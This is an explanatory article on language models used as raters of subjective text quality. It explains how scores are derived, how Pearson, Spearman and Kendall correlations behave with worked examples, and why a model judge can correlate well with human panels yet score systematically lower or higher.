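# Language models as raters of subjective quality: correlation with human raters and the tendency to score lower

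## What does it mean for a language model to rate quality?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Since 2023, researchers and companies have also used these models to grade text. They show the model a summary, an essay or a chatbot's answer, describe a quality such as clarity or informativeness, and ask for a number, usually between 1 and 5. A model used this way is called an LLM rater, or LLM judge. People use LLM raters mostly because human readers are slow and expensive, and a software team that changes its product daily cannot call back the same readers every day.

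To test whether a model's ratings can be trusted, researchers have people rate the same texts and compare the two sets of ratings. They look at whether the ratings agree about which texts are better, usually measured with a correlation, and whether they fall in the same part of the scale. These are separate questions, because a model could rank a hundred summaries exactly as a panel of editors does and still score each one a point lower.

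### From instructions to a score

In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, for example, Chiang and Lee (2023) had three certified English teachers and several language models rate the same 400 short stories. People had written half of the stories in response to prompts on a Reddit forum, and GPT-2, an early and fairly weak language model, wrote the other half from the same prompts. Each teacher rated every story from 1 to 5 on how grammatically correct it was, how well its sentences fitted together, how enjoyable it was, and how relevant it was to the prompt. The models received the same instructions and questions. The main difference was that the teachers picked one of five options, whereas the models wrote free text, from which Chiang and Lee extracted the number using a few simple rules.

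Each story is an item. Enjoyability and relevance are dimensions, meaning qualities that raters score separately. The teachers are the human panel. A rubric is a set of written criteria for what each score means. Chiang and Lee's questions included almost no rubric, only a note that 1 was the lowest score.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gives the model more detailed instructions. Its prompt for rating news summaries states the task and defines coherence, scored from 1 to 5, as the collective quality of all the sentences, which should build into an organised whole. The model turns that definition into a short list of steps (find the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them in a logical order, assign a score). The article and the summary come next, followed by a blank form for the coherence score alone. In the paper's worked example, the article reports that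 Paul Merson restarted a row with the Tottenham midfielder Andros Townsend after Townsend came on as a very late substitute. In the summary, which scores 2.59, Merson is the one who comes on.

### How a scale of 1 to 5 yields 2.59

Before producing each token, or piece of output, a language model computes a probability for every possible token. When the next token is the score, each of the digits 1 to 5 has a probability, and there are several ways to turn those probabilities into a rating.

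The simplest is to let the model produce one digit and write it down. Liu and colleagues noticed two drawbacks. On some tasks a single digit, such as 3, dominates the scores, and whole numbers leave many items tied even when one is slightly better than another. They took the expected value instead, which means multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 are 0.08, 0.42, 0.36, 0.11 and 0.03. (These are invented, but they reproduce the score in the example.) Then:

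score = (1 × 0.08) + (2 × 0.42) + (3 × 0.36) + (4 × 0.11) + (5 × 0.03) = 2.59

The most likely digit is 2, so using only the most likely answer would have lowered this summary's score by more than half a point, with the same model and prompt.

Token probabilities are not available for some models, including GPT-4 when Liu and colleagues used it, so they drew 20 answers for each item and estimated the probabilities from those. With the numbers above, 20 draws might give two 1s, eight 2s, seven 3s, two 4s and one 5, which average 2.60. The standard error of this average is about 0.2 points with 20 draws and about 0.5 with three, the number Chiang and Lee drew from most of their models.

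Sampling is also safer when the model writes out its reasoning before the score. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the probabilities of the digits then depend on the particular reasoning the model has written, and another run might produce different reasoning and a different digit. The remedy is to run the model several times, generating the reasoning anew each time, and count how often each score comes up.

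Whether it is worth having a model reason about its rating seems to depend on the model. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested a mid-2023 version of ChatGPT on the coherence of news summaries. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.34 when the prompt asked for only a score and 0.64 when it asked for an analysis first. Asking for an explanation after the score also raised the correlation, to 0.56, which is odd because the explanation could not have influenced a score already written. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, ran 11 models on 20 datasets, using the human annotators' own instructions as prompts where these were still available, and found no systematic gain from step-by-step reasoning. This second study is the better guide because it is broader, and the ChatGPT result probably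 reflects that model more than language models in general.

Repeated answers from one model share whatever standard the model applies, so averaging them is not equivalent to averaging ratings from a panel. Chiang and Lee drew that analogy, treating three samples like three evaluators. If the model's standard is strict, the average of 20 answers is steadier than a single answer but just as strict.

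### The qualities themselves

Four dimensions come up again and again. A one-line rubric for each might read as follows.

| Dimension | What the rater judges | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | How much of substance the text conveys | Generic or empty | Gives the key points concretely |
| Clarity | How easily a reader can tell what the text means | Meaning is a guess | Meaning is plain at first reading |
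| Relevance | How well the content fits the source or question | Off the subject | Keeps to what matters |
| Fluency | How well-formed the individual sentences are | Unreadable | Grammatical and natural |

Published definitions of informativeness differ. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) defines an informative summary as one that conveys the key points of its source. *Coherent Comment Generation for Chinese Articles with a Graph-to-Sequence Model* (2019) defines the informativeness of a reader comment as the amount of concrete information in it, and counts a comment that would suit many news stories as general. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) also includes novelty and enjoyment in its definition. Clarity often has no scale of its own. The 2022 paper, for example, includes it in fluency, where the top score requires text that is "very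 easy to understand".

The dimensions can come apart completely. Take this summary of a long report on a council meeting:

> The council met on Tuesday. Its members discussed several important issues. They listened to one another and reached a number of decisions.

It is easy to understand and has no grammatical errors, so it deserves a 5 for clarity and a 5 for fluency. But it would fit nearly any council meeting and tells the reader nothing about what happened, so its informativeness is a 1. "The council voted 7 to 4 to close the Mill Road library" is shorter and far more informative.

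Human raters sometimes score a summary low on fluency but high on relevance. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected human ratings of machine-written news summaries, and its dataset has since become a standard test for LLM judges. One summary, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, contains the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". Experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 4.3 for relevance.

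Raters do not always keep the labels distinct. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) counted more than 27 criteria in its field and found that nearly half the uses of "fluency" meant grammaticality or naturalness. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) asked annotators to score summaries separately on fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance, found that agreement between them was close to zero, and cut the list to two criteria. A prompt therefore has to define its terms. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) includes definitions of fluency that range from a bare statement that it measures whether the text is fluent to a description of each score.

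### Whose judgment counts as the reference

Ratings like these are subjective in the sense that competent raters can disagree and no answer key exists to settle the matter. Chiang and Lee's three qualified teachers read the same human-written stories, but all three gave the same enjoyability score to only 9.5% of them. Grammar ratings were also open to dispute. One teacher rejected a ChatGPT rating because it had counted punctuation errors as grammatical errors, which she did not think they were, and the instructions did not specify how to treat them.

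The reference is always a particular group of people, and groups differ in training and expertise. Trained raters have practised applying the rubric. Domain experts, such as physicians rating medical answers, know the subject but may never have seen the rubric before. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and volunteers may have neither training nor expertise. *Newsroom* (2018), a summarisation dataset, used three crowdworkers per summary. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes another dataset whose raters were three college students fluent in English. Chiang and Lee hired teachers because earlier research had found that Mechanical Turk workers could not tell GPT-2's stories from human ones.

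The choice of human raters can change a score by more than a point. Fabbri and colleagues had three experts and five crowdworkers rate the same summaries. For another summary of the palace guard story, the experts' average was 5.0 on all four dimensions, while the crowdworkers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 3.8. For a summary about the footballer Radamel Falcao, the experts' average for consistency with the article was 2.0, and the crowdworkers' was 3.6. A model that gave the Falcao summary a 3 for consistency would be lenient compared with the experts but severe compared with the crowdworkers, so any claim that models "score low" should specify which people they are compared with.

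It also matters whether the reference is one person's rating or the panel mean, which is the average over everyone who rated the item. A single rating is a whole number and reflects that person's quirks. A panel mean can fall between whole numbers and averages out some of those quirks, but it can also hide disagreement. For example, a mean of 3 may come from three raters who all chose 3, or from ratings of 1, 3 and 5.

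### Three things to do with a rating

How good a judge has to be depends on what its scores are for. Someone who wants the best ten of a hundred summaries needs only the right order. The judge may be a point too harsh throughout without changing which ten come out on top. (For this purpose it can also skip the scale and compare two texts directly, an approach that Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, call side-by-side rating.)

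Comparing two systems by their average scores is a different task from ranking individual items. Errors on individual items can cancel out, and a judge's harshness doesn't affect the comparison if it is equally harsh to both systems. In Chiang and Lee's study, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, gave human-written stories a higher average grammar score than GPT-2's stories, as the teachers did. But within the human-written stories, its grammar scores agreed only weakly with the teachers' on which stories were better, with a Kendall correlation (which compares the order of pairs) of 0.14.

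When an item must reach a pass mark, how high or low the judge scores determines whether it passes. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) of Salesforce point out that companies nearly always use hard thresholds before releasing a product, such as a coherence score of at least 4. A high correlation with human ratings does not guarantee that the right items pass. They also note that when a company switches to a harsher judge, an unchanged product can start failing its tests.

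The story experiment supplies numbers for this too. On how well the sentences fitted together, the average scores were:

| Rater | Human-written stories | GPT-2 stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 4.29 | 3.19 | 1.10 |
| ChatGPT | 3.55 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 0.28 |

All three rated the human writers above GPT-2, and ChatGPT's margin was almost the same as the teachers'. If passing required an average of 4, only the human writers would pass on the teachers' ratings, neither would pass on ChatGPT's, and both would pass on text-davinci-003's.

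### How the practice began, and how often anyone checks it

Before 2023, automatic evaluation mostly meant counting the words that a text shared with a human-written reference text. That year, several groups tried prompting a language model for ratings instead. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* and the first version of G-Eval appeared in March, and Chiang and Lee's story experiment followed in May. Liu and colleagues reported that G-Eval, running on GPT-4, reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the expert ratings in SummEval, compared with 0.165 for ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure. The models used as judges in those studies are long out of date, but researchers still use the method and still report a correlation as proof that it works.

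Many papers now use LLM judges without explicitly comparing them with human ratings. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract evaluation details from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, then narrowed these to 3,334 on text generation. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of those papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. By then, human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, 254 (37.4%) explicitly compared it with human ratings. This count is approximate because the automated extraction agreed with human readers about 89% of the time on whether a paper contained such a comparison.

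Convenience explains only part of the gap. Another 179 papers collected both model and human ratings but reported no comparison. In about three quarters of these, the model and the people scored at least one of the same qualities, so the data for a check probably already existed. Yang and colleagues also reviewed 70 papers by hand to see how the reported checks turned out. The models did moderately well on overall quality, but their median correlation with human ratings was around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence.

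## What do Pearson and Spearman correlations show?

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how two raters' scores vary together. At 1 the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and at −1 one rater's scores fall as the other's rise. Most checks of LLM judges report either Pearson's r, which measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line, or Spearman's ρ (rho), which measures how similarly the two raters order the items.

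Suppose a human panel and a model rate six summaries for clarity, with these invented results:

| Item | Panel mean | Model score | Panel deviation | Model deviation | Panel rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2 | −1.67 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 2 | −0.67 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 3.5 | 3 | −0.17 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| D | 4.0 | 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| E | 4.5 | 4 | 0.83 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
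| F | 5.0 | 4 | 1.33 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

A deviation is a score minus that rater's own average, which is 3.67 for the panel and 3 for the model. Writing h for a human score, m for a model score, and h̄ and m̄ for their averages, Pearson's formula is:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

The numerator multiplies the two raters' deviations for each item and adds up the products. A product is positive when both raters put the item on the same side of their own averages, so the sum is larger when they tend to agree about which items are better than average. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. Here the products add up to 4.5, and the two raters' squared deviations add up to 5.83 and 4, so r = 4.5 / √(5.83 × 4) = 0.93.

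Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks. Items with equal scores each get the average of the ranks they would have taken up, so A and B both have a model rank of 1.5. This gives ρ = 16 / √(17.5 × 16) = 0.96. Many textbooks give a shortcut based on the differences between ranks, but it is exact only when there are no ties.

### Why a harsher judge can have the same correlation

If every model score were 1 point lower, the scores would be 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and their average would drop from 3 to 2. Because the scores and their average would all drop by the same amount, the deviations and ranks in the table wouldn't change, and r and ρ would still be 0.93 and 0.96. But the model would score 1.67 points below the panel on average, instead of 0.67.

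In general, adding a constant to one rater's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves r unchanged. If every model score m becomes a + bm, where b is positive, the average becomes a + bm̄ and each deviation becomes b(m − m̄). This multiplies the numerator of the formula by b. It also multiplies the denominator by b, because the square root of b² is b, so the two factors cancel.

Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves Spearman's ρ unchanged, because higher scores stay higher and tied scores stay tied, so every rank stays the same. For example, squaring a set of positive scores does not change ρ but usually changes r.

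Judges with similar correlations can differ widely in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 LLM judges on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which markers score out of 1,000. The judges' correlations with the human total scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart in severity.

The proof no longer applies if a harsher judge's scores would fall below the bottom of the scale. Suppose the six-item model becomes two points harsher but cannot go below 1. Its scores are now 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, which gives r = 0.78 and ρ = 0.83. The correlations drop because items that used to differ are now tied at 1.

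### When the two coefficients disagree

On most data r and ρ are close, but they differ when the relationship is curved. If the model had scored the six summaries 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0 and 5.0, its order would match the panel's exactly and ρ would be 1. Pearson's r would be only 0.75, because the points follow a curve that is nearly flat at first and then rises steeply.

An outlier can have the opposite effect. Suppose the panel scores five decent summaries 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 and 4.8, and the model scores them 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Both correlations are zero. If we add one garbled summary that the panel and the model both score 1, r rises to 0.88 and ρ to 0.46, but the model's scores are still no use for choosing among the decent summaries. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives a more extreme case, in which a single distant point raises r to 0.99.

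Ties matter most on short scales, where a hundred items may have to share five scores. Suppose the panel and the model each rate ten summaries, and each gives one 1, eight 4s and one 5. They give the 1 to the same summary but the 5 to different ones. Pearson's r is then 0.90 and Spearman's ρ is 0.50. Agreement on the 1 dominates r because the 1 is far below the 4s, while the 5 is just above them. Spearman's ρ uses ranks instead. The eight 4s share rank 5.5, and the 1 and the 5, at ranks 1 and 10, are equally far from it, so disagreeing about the 5 lowers ρ as much as agreeing about the 1 raises it. I would trust neither number on its own here, since a count of the disagreements is more informative.

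The way researchers combine repeated scores can also affect the correlation, since medians produce more ties than means. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Sonnet rate the relevance of news summaries 20 times each. On the summaries where all three human experts agreed, ρ was 0.49 using medians and 0.60 using means. The experts' median and mean were identical for those summaries, so the difference came entirely from how the researchers combined the model's scores.

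### Kendall's tau as an alternative for tied scores

Kendall's tau compares items two at a time. A pair is concordant if both raters score the same item higher, and discordant if they disagree about which is higher. A pair that either rater ties is neither. Let C and D be the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, Tₕ the pairs tied only by the humans, and Tₘ the pairs tied only by the model. Two common versions are:

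tau-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₘ)]

tau-c = 2(C − D) / [n²(k − 1)/k]

Here n is the number of items, and k is the number of different scores used by whichever rater used fewer. The six summaries form 15 pairs, of which 12 are concordant, none are discordant and three are tied by the model. That gives tau-b = 12 / √(12 × 15) = 0.89 and tau-c = 24 / 24 = 1.00. The model loses credit under tau-b for failing to separate three pairs. Tau-c allows for the fact that nobody can put six items in a complete order using three scores, which makes it a reasonable choice when a model gives whole numbers and the panel means take many values. (Deutsch and colleagues print tau-c without the 2, which halves every value.)

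LLM judges often give different outputs the same score. In the same paper, Deutsch and colleagues examined pairs of English–German translations of the same source sentence. A GPT-4 judge gave equal scores to 69.6% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for COMET-22, a metric trained to predict quality on a continuous scale.

Some of those ties may be correct, but neither version of tau gives a judge credit for correctly scoring two items as equal. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores the items 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which puts one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives different scores to the items in six pairs that the humans tied. Their tau-b values are almost the same, 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues recommend counting the share of pairs that a metric gets right, including ties,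 which gives 0.93 and 0.60.

All these coefficients are undefined when a rater gives every item the same score, because the calculation divides zero by zero. Researchers who calculate a correlation for each source text and average the results usually drop those cases. A metric can then raise its average by giving all the items for a hard source text the same score. Deutsch and colleagues raised a metric's average this way by rounding its scores into a few bands.

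### What a p-value tests

The p-value reported with a correlation is the probability of getting a correlation at least that far from zero if the model's scores and the human scores had no association. One way to estimate it is to shuffle the model's scores among the items thousands of times and calculate how often the shuffled scores give a correlation at least as far from zero as the original one. For the six summaries, where r = 0.93, the standard formula gives p = 0.007.

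A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that the model's ratings are unrelated to human ratings. With enough items, almost any association will be statistically significant, even one too weak to justify relying on the rater. At 1,000 items, r = 0.07 has a p-value of about 0.03, although a straight line fitted to those scores would account for only about 0.5% of the variation in human ratings.

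A model's ratings can correlate moderately with human ratings and still have obvious faults. In the SummEval data, Elangovan and colleagues found a correlation of ρ = 0.56 between Mistral Large 2's coherence ratings and the human experts'. With 1,600 summaries, the p-value is tiny. But the model never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, while the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. A better test of whether a model can replace human raters would compare its agreement with the panel to that of another qualified person.

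A large p-value is no proof of the opposite. With few items, a useful judge can easily fail the test.

### How uncertain is a correlation?

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives a range for the underlying correlation. The usual method, the Fisher transformation, converts r to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal, adds a margin on each side, and converts back. For r = 0.60 on 50 items:

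1. Transform the correlation: ½ ln[(1 + 0.60) / (1 − 0.60)] = 0.693.
2. Find the standard error: 1 / √(50 − 3) = 0.146.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors each way: 0.407 to 0.979.
4. Convert back with the hyperbolic tangent: 0.39 to 0.75.

So a judge with r = 0.60 on 50 items might have a fairly weak or a strong underlying correlation. For the six summaries, the same steps give an interval from 0.49 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.93.

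The interval for Spearman's ρ is slightly wider. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give the adjustment, which multiplies the standard error by √(1 + ρ²/2). For ρ = 0.60 on 50 items, the interval is 0.36 to 0.76. They note that the method assumes scores are normally distributed, and that the scores in their datasets mostly weren't.

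The formula also treats the 50 items as independent, but often they aren't. If the items are five summaries of each of ten articles, one confusing article may distort the ratings of all five of its summaries. The data then contain less information than 50 unrelated summaries would.

Resampling by source article gives a confidence interval for the correlation that accounts for the grouping of summaries by article. Each sample consists of ten random draws from the ten articles, with repeats allowed, and includes all five summaries of an article each time it is drawn. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the correlations from a few thousand such samples. Resampling individual summaries would break up the groups and usually make the interval too narrow.

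If a conclusion is meant to hold for new summarisation systems as well as new articles, both need resampling. Deutsch, Dror and Roth tested this by splitting their data in two and checking how often a 95% interval from one half contained the correlation in the other. For correlations between system averages in SummEval, the interval contained it 70% of the time when they resampled only the articles, 81% when they resampled only the systems, and 98% when they resampled both. On an older dataset, resampling both reached only 82%.

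Intervals also help prevent readers from reading too much into rankings of judges. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports correlations with human ratings for two small open models, 0.275 for Llama-3-8B (interval 0.145 to 0.405) and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B (0.178 to 0.491). The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether one judge is better, because both rated the same items and their errors may be related. The direct method is to resample the items many times, calculate both correlations each time, and look at the range of the difference.

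### Items and systems

The correlations so far are item-level, comparing scores for individual outputs. A system-level correlation first averages the scores of everything each system produced, then compares the averages. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, distinguish four ways of grouping the same scores. For SummEval, which has 16 systems and 100 articles, they work out as follows:

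| Grouping | Calculation | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs together | One correlation over 1,600 pairs of scores | The judge tracks the overall mixture of differences |
| Within each article | 100 correlations over 16 summaries each, averaged | The judge can pick the better summary of an article |
| Within each system | 16 correlations over 100 summaries each, averaged | The judge can tell a system's good days from its bad ones |
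| System averages | One correlation over 16 pairs of averages | The judge can tell which systems are better |

Gao and colleagues evaluated 32 automatic metrics, 18 of them LLM judges with different models and settings, using every combination of grouping and coefficient (r, ρ and tau). On SummEval, no two of the 12 combinations produced the same ranking of the metrics, and changing the grouping made more difference than changing the coefficient. When a paper reports "a correlation of 0.6", the grouping is therefore more important to know than the coefficient.

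System-level correlations tend to be higher than correlations across individual outputs, because averaging partly cancels errors. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had people and three LLM judges rate 300 responses from 25 models on traits such as caution. Depending on the trait, r ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 across individual responses and from 0.38 to 0.78 across the 25 model averages.

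A system-level correlation can be high even when the judge scores one system very differently from human raters. *FindLink* (2026) reported r = 0.958 (interval 0.854 to 0.989) between human and LLM-judge averages for 12 systems that assess scientific connections. Human raters gave one of these systems, Hunyuan-7B, 3.48 out of 5, while the judge gave it 2.25.

### Five models and a correlation of 0.60

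An April 2026 study shows how little a system-level correlation can establish when there are few systems. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, asked five language models to explain in one sentence what a speaker meant, for each of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 sentences. Four trained evaluators worked on a sample of 60, 12 from each model, with three of them rating each sentence. The averages, on a scale of 1 to 5, were:

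| Model | Human average | Judge average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.05 | 4.82 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 3.94 | 4.94 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.78 | 4.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.58 | 4.14 |
| Command R+ | 3.48 | 4.54 |

These averages give ρ = 0.60 with p = 0.28. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and 21 of those match the human order at least this well, so a judge ranking at random would do at least as well more than one time in six. The Fisher method, though crude with five points, gives an interval from about −0.67 to 0.98, which excludes very little.

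Han and colleagues conclude that the judge is better suited to ruling out weak models than to choosing the best one, since it put the same two models at the bottom as people did. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. A random ranking would put those two at the bottom one time in ten, and Gemini was an easy case because its sentences often broke off in the middle. The judge's average also leaves out two safety scores because they correlated negatively with the human ratings, and choosing components after seeing the results tends to inflate a correlation.

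The study also compared individual scores. The judge's faithfulness score had ρ = 0.90 with the human ratings of coherence, and the paper gives p = 0.04. That p-value comes from an approximation that is poor for five points. Of the 120 possible orderings, 10 give a correlation at least this far from zero in either direction, so the exact p-value is 0.083. This correlation was also one of 20 in the same table, and about one in 20 should have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if none of the scores are related.

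The judge's coherence score had the highest correlation with overall human quality, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.67. But the judge gave 59 of the 60 sampled sentences the top mark for coherence, and its averages for Llama and Command R+ were 4.994 and 4.997. Swapping those two systems in the ranking would have raised ρ to 0.87. Rank correlations treat a gap of 0.003 points between neighbours in the ranking the same as a gap of a whole point. According to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems*, the organisers of a long-running machine translation competition switched to Pearson's r for system averages in 2014 for this reason.

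### How pooling creates or hides a correlation

Mixing groups of items can produce a correlation that exists in none of them. In this invented example, the two groups could be two dimensions, such as fluency and informativeness, or the outputs of two systems:

| Group | Panel mean | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 5 | 2 |
| A | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| A | 5.0 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2.0 | 2 | 3 |
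| B | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3.0 | 2 | 5 |
| *r within each group* | | 0 | 1 |
| *r over all six* | | 0.88 | −0.16 |

Judge 1 cannot order the items within either group, but it scores everything in group A above everything in group B, as the panel does, and that alone produces r = 0.88. If the groups are fluency and informativeness, the judge has captured only that these texts are more fluent than informative. Judge 2 orders the items within both groups perfectly but gives group B higher scores, perhaps because of the style of the system that produced it, so the pooled correlation is slightly negative.

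*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) shows a similar but milder pattern. Sixteen managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated ten business recommendations on four dimensions. Across all 40 scores, ρ was 0.715 (p < 0.001). Within each dimension, it was 0.915 for quality of justification, 0.898 for keeping to constraints, 0.700 for agreement with the decision and 0.530 for actionability.

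The pooled figure doesn't show how well the judge did on the first two. One likely reason is that managers gave their highest average score to keeping to constraints, while the judge gave it its lowest. The pooled p-value is also too low, because it was calculated as if the 40 scores of ten recommendations were independent. Despite these correlations, the judge gave lower scores on average than the managers (3.53 versus 4.58).

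### How a narrow range of quality lowers a correlation

A judge's correlation depends on the items as well as the judge. Suppose a model's score equals the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If quality varies among the items with a standard deviation of 1 point, the score's correlation with true quality is r = 1 / √(1² + 0.5²) = 0.89. If quality varies with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, r = 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.51. The correlation is lower in the second case because the items differ less in quality, even though the judge is equally accurate in both.

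This may explain the weak result for actionability in the managers' study. The managers and the judge both gave high marks almost throughout, averaging 4.61 and 4.10, and with only ten items the correlation (ρ = 0.530) had a p-value of 0.115. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports an even weaker result when GPT-4o marked models' answers to open-ended questions from Japan's national school assessment. For Japanese language, the correlation between human-marked and GPT-4o-marked accuracy was about zero across all the models tested, and −0.598 when the open-weight models were excluded. There were only four questions, and the human-marked accuracies were all near 25%, so neither correlation is good evidence of how well GPT-4o marks answers.

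Researchers can also widen the range of scores deliberately. Contreras chose the 300 responses to include low, middle and high scores from the LLM judges, and warns that this raised the agreement figures. On ordinary responses, a judge's scores will probably correlate less well with people's scores than they do on such a sample.

System-level correlations have the same weakness, because benchmarks often include systems that are easy to tell apart. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) recalculated the correlation for ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, using only pairs of systems with similar scores. In the papers they surveyed, a new summarisation system typically beat the previous one by about 0.5 ROUGE points. For pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgment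 was close to zero.

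## How should a scatter plot be read against the y=x line?

A scatter plot shows both whether the model orders items as people do and whether it scores them at the same level. Each point is an item, usually with its human score on the horizontal axis and its model score on the vertical axis. The two scores are equal along the diagonal y=x. The model scored items below the diagonal lower than people did, and items above it higher. A point's vertical offset from the diagonal is the model's score minus the human score, so it is negative below the line. The average of these offsets is the signed gap.

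In the six-summary example, the panel and the model both gave summary A a 2, so it is on the diagonal. The other five are below the diagonal, C and E by half a point and B, D and F by a whole point. The signed gap is (0 − 1 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 − 1) / 6 = −0.67. The points also rise from left to right, which is what the correlation of 0.93 describes.

Swapping the axes reverses the reading, because the same five points then lie above the line. Published plots use both arrangements. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots answer people differently according to sex, race or religion, and plots human ratings on the vertical axis against the judge's on the horizontal. In that plot, a point below the diagonal is an answer that people scored lower than the judge did. The scale is also the reverse of most quality scales,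 since 5 means strong bias, so a judge that gives higher scores than people do is stricter.

### What the common patterns mean

The simplest pattern is a band of points parallel to the diagonal, which means the model is harsher or more lenient than the human raters by about the same amount at every level of quality. The two group averages in Chiang and Lee's story experiment fit this pattern. ChatGPT's average rating for how well the sentences went together was 0.74 points below the teachers' for human-written stories and 0.71 points below for GPT-2's stories.

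In another common pattern, the points follow a line with a slope below 1 that crosses the diagonal. Suppose a model's typical score is 1.5 plus half the human score. It gives a 2 where people give a 1, a 3 where they give a 3, and a 4 where they give a 5. This is called compression, and it means that weak items score too high and strong ones too low. The signed gap then depends on which items are in the test. If the human scores average 4, the model is half a point too low on average, and if they average 2, it is half a point too high. Two accurate studies of this model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about its severity.

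The slope can be close to zero. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, scored scientific manuscripts that human reviewers had already scored. The human averages were 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline manuscripts and 6.8 for clear acceptances. When the models saw only the text, their averages were between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. All the groups lie above the diagonal, the rejected manuscripts by more than three and a half points and the accepted ones by less than half a point.

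Slopes above 1 also occur. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into roughly readable source code, which a language model can then tidy. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), one person and an LLM judge rated 20 pairs of raw and tidied code. Both preferred the tidied version in nearly every pair, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.77, but the judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the person's. Almost all the disagreement was about the raw code, so on a scatter plot the tidied code would be near the diagonal and the raw code well below it. With only one human rater, it is impossible to tell from this study whether the judge was too harsh on the raw code or the person too kind.

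A wide cloud around the diagonal means the two raters often disagree about individual items, even if their differences average to zero. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compared the quality levels that a university department gave 58 of its journal articles with the average of 30 scores from each of several models. Articles at higher levels tended to get higher model scores, but the scores for different levels overlapped so much that no range of model scores corresponded to a single human level.

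The spread of the points includes the human raters' own inconsistency. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, point out that even a perfect new instrument will disagree with an old one whose readings vary. It therefore helps to know how much two people would differ. Staab and colleagues found that the differences between a person and their model judge, GPT-5-mini, had much the same distribution as the differences between two people. In the decompiled-code study, the human rater scored four pairs twice, and the two sets of scores differed by 0.94 points on average. A model that differed from that rater by a point would match the rater's scores about as well as the rater did on a second scoring.

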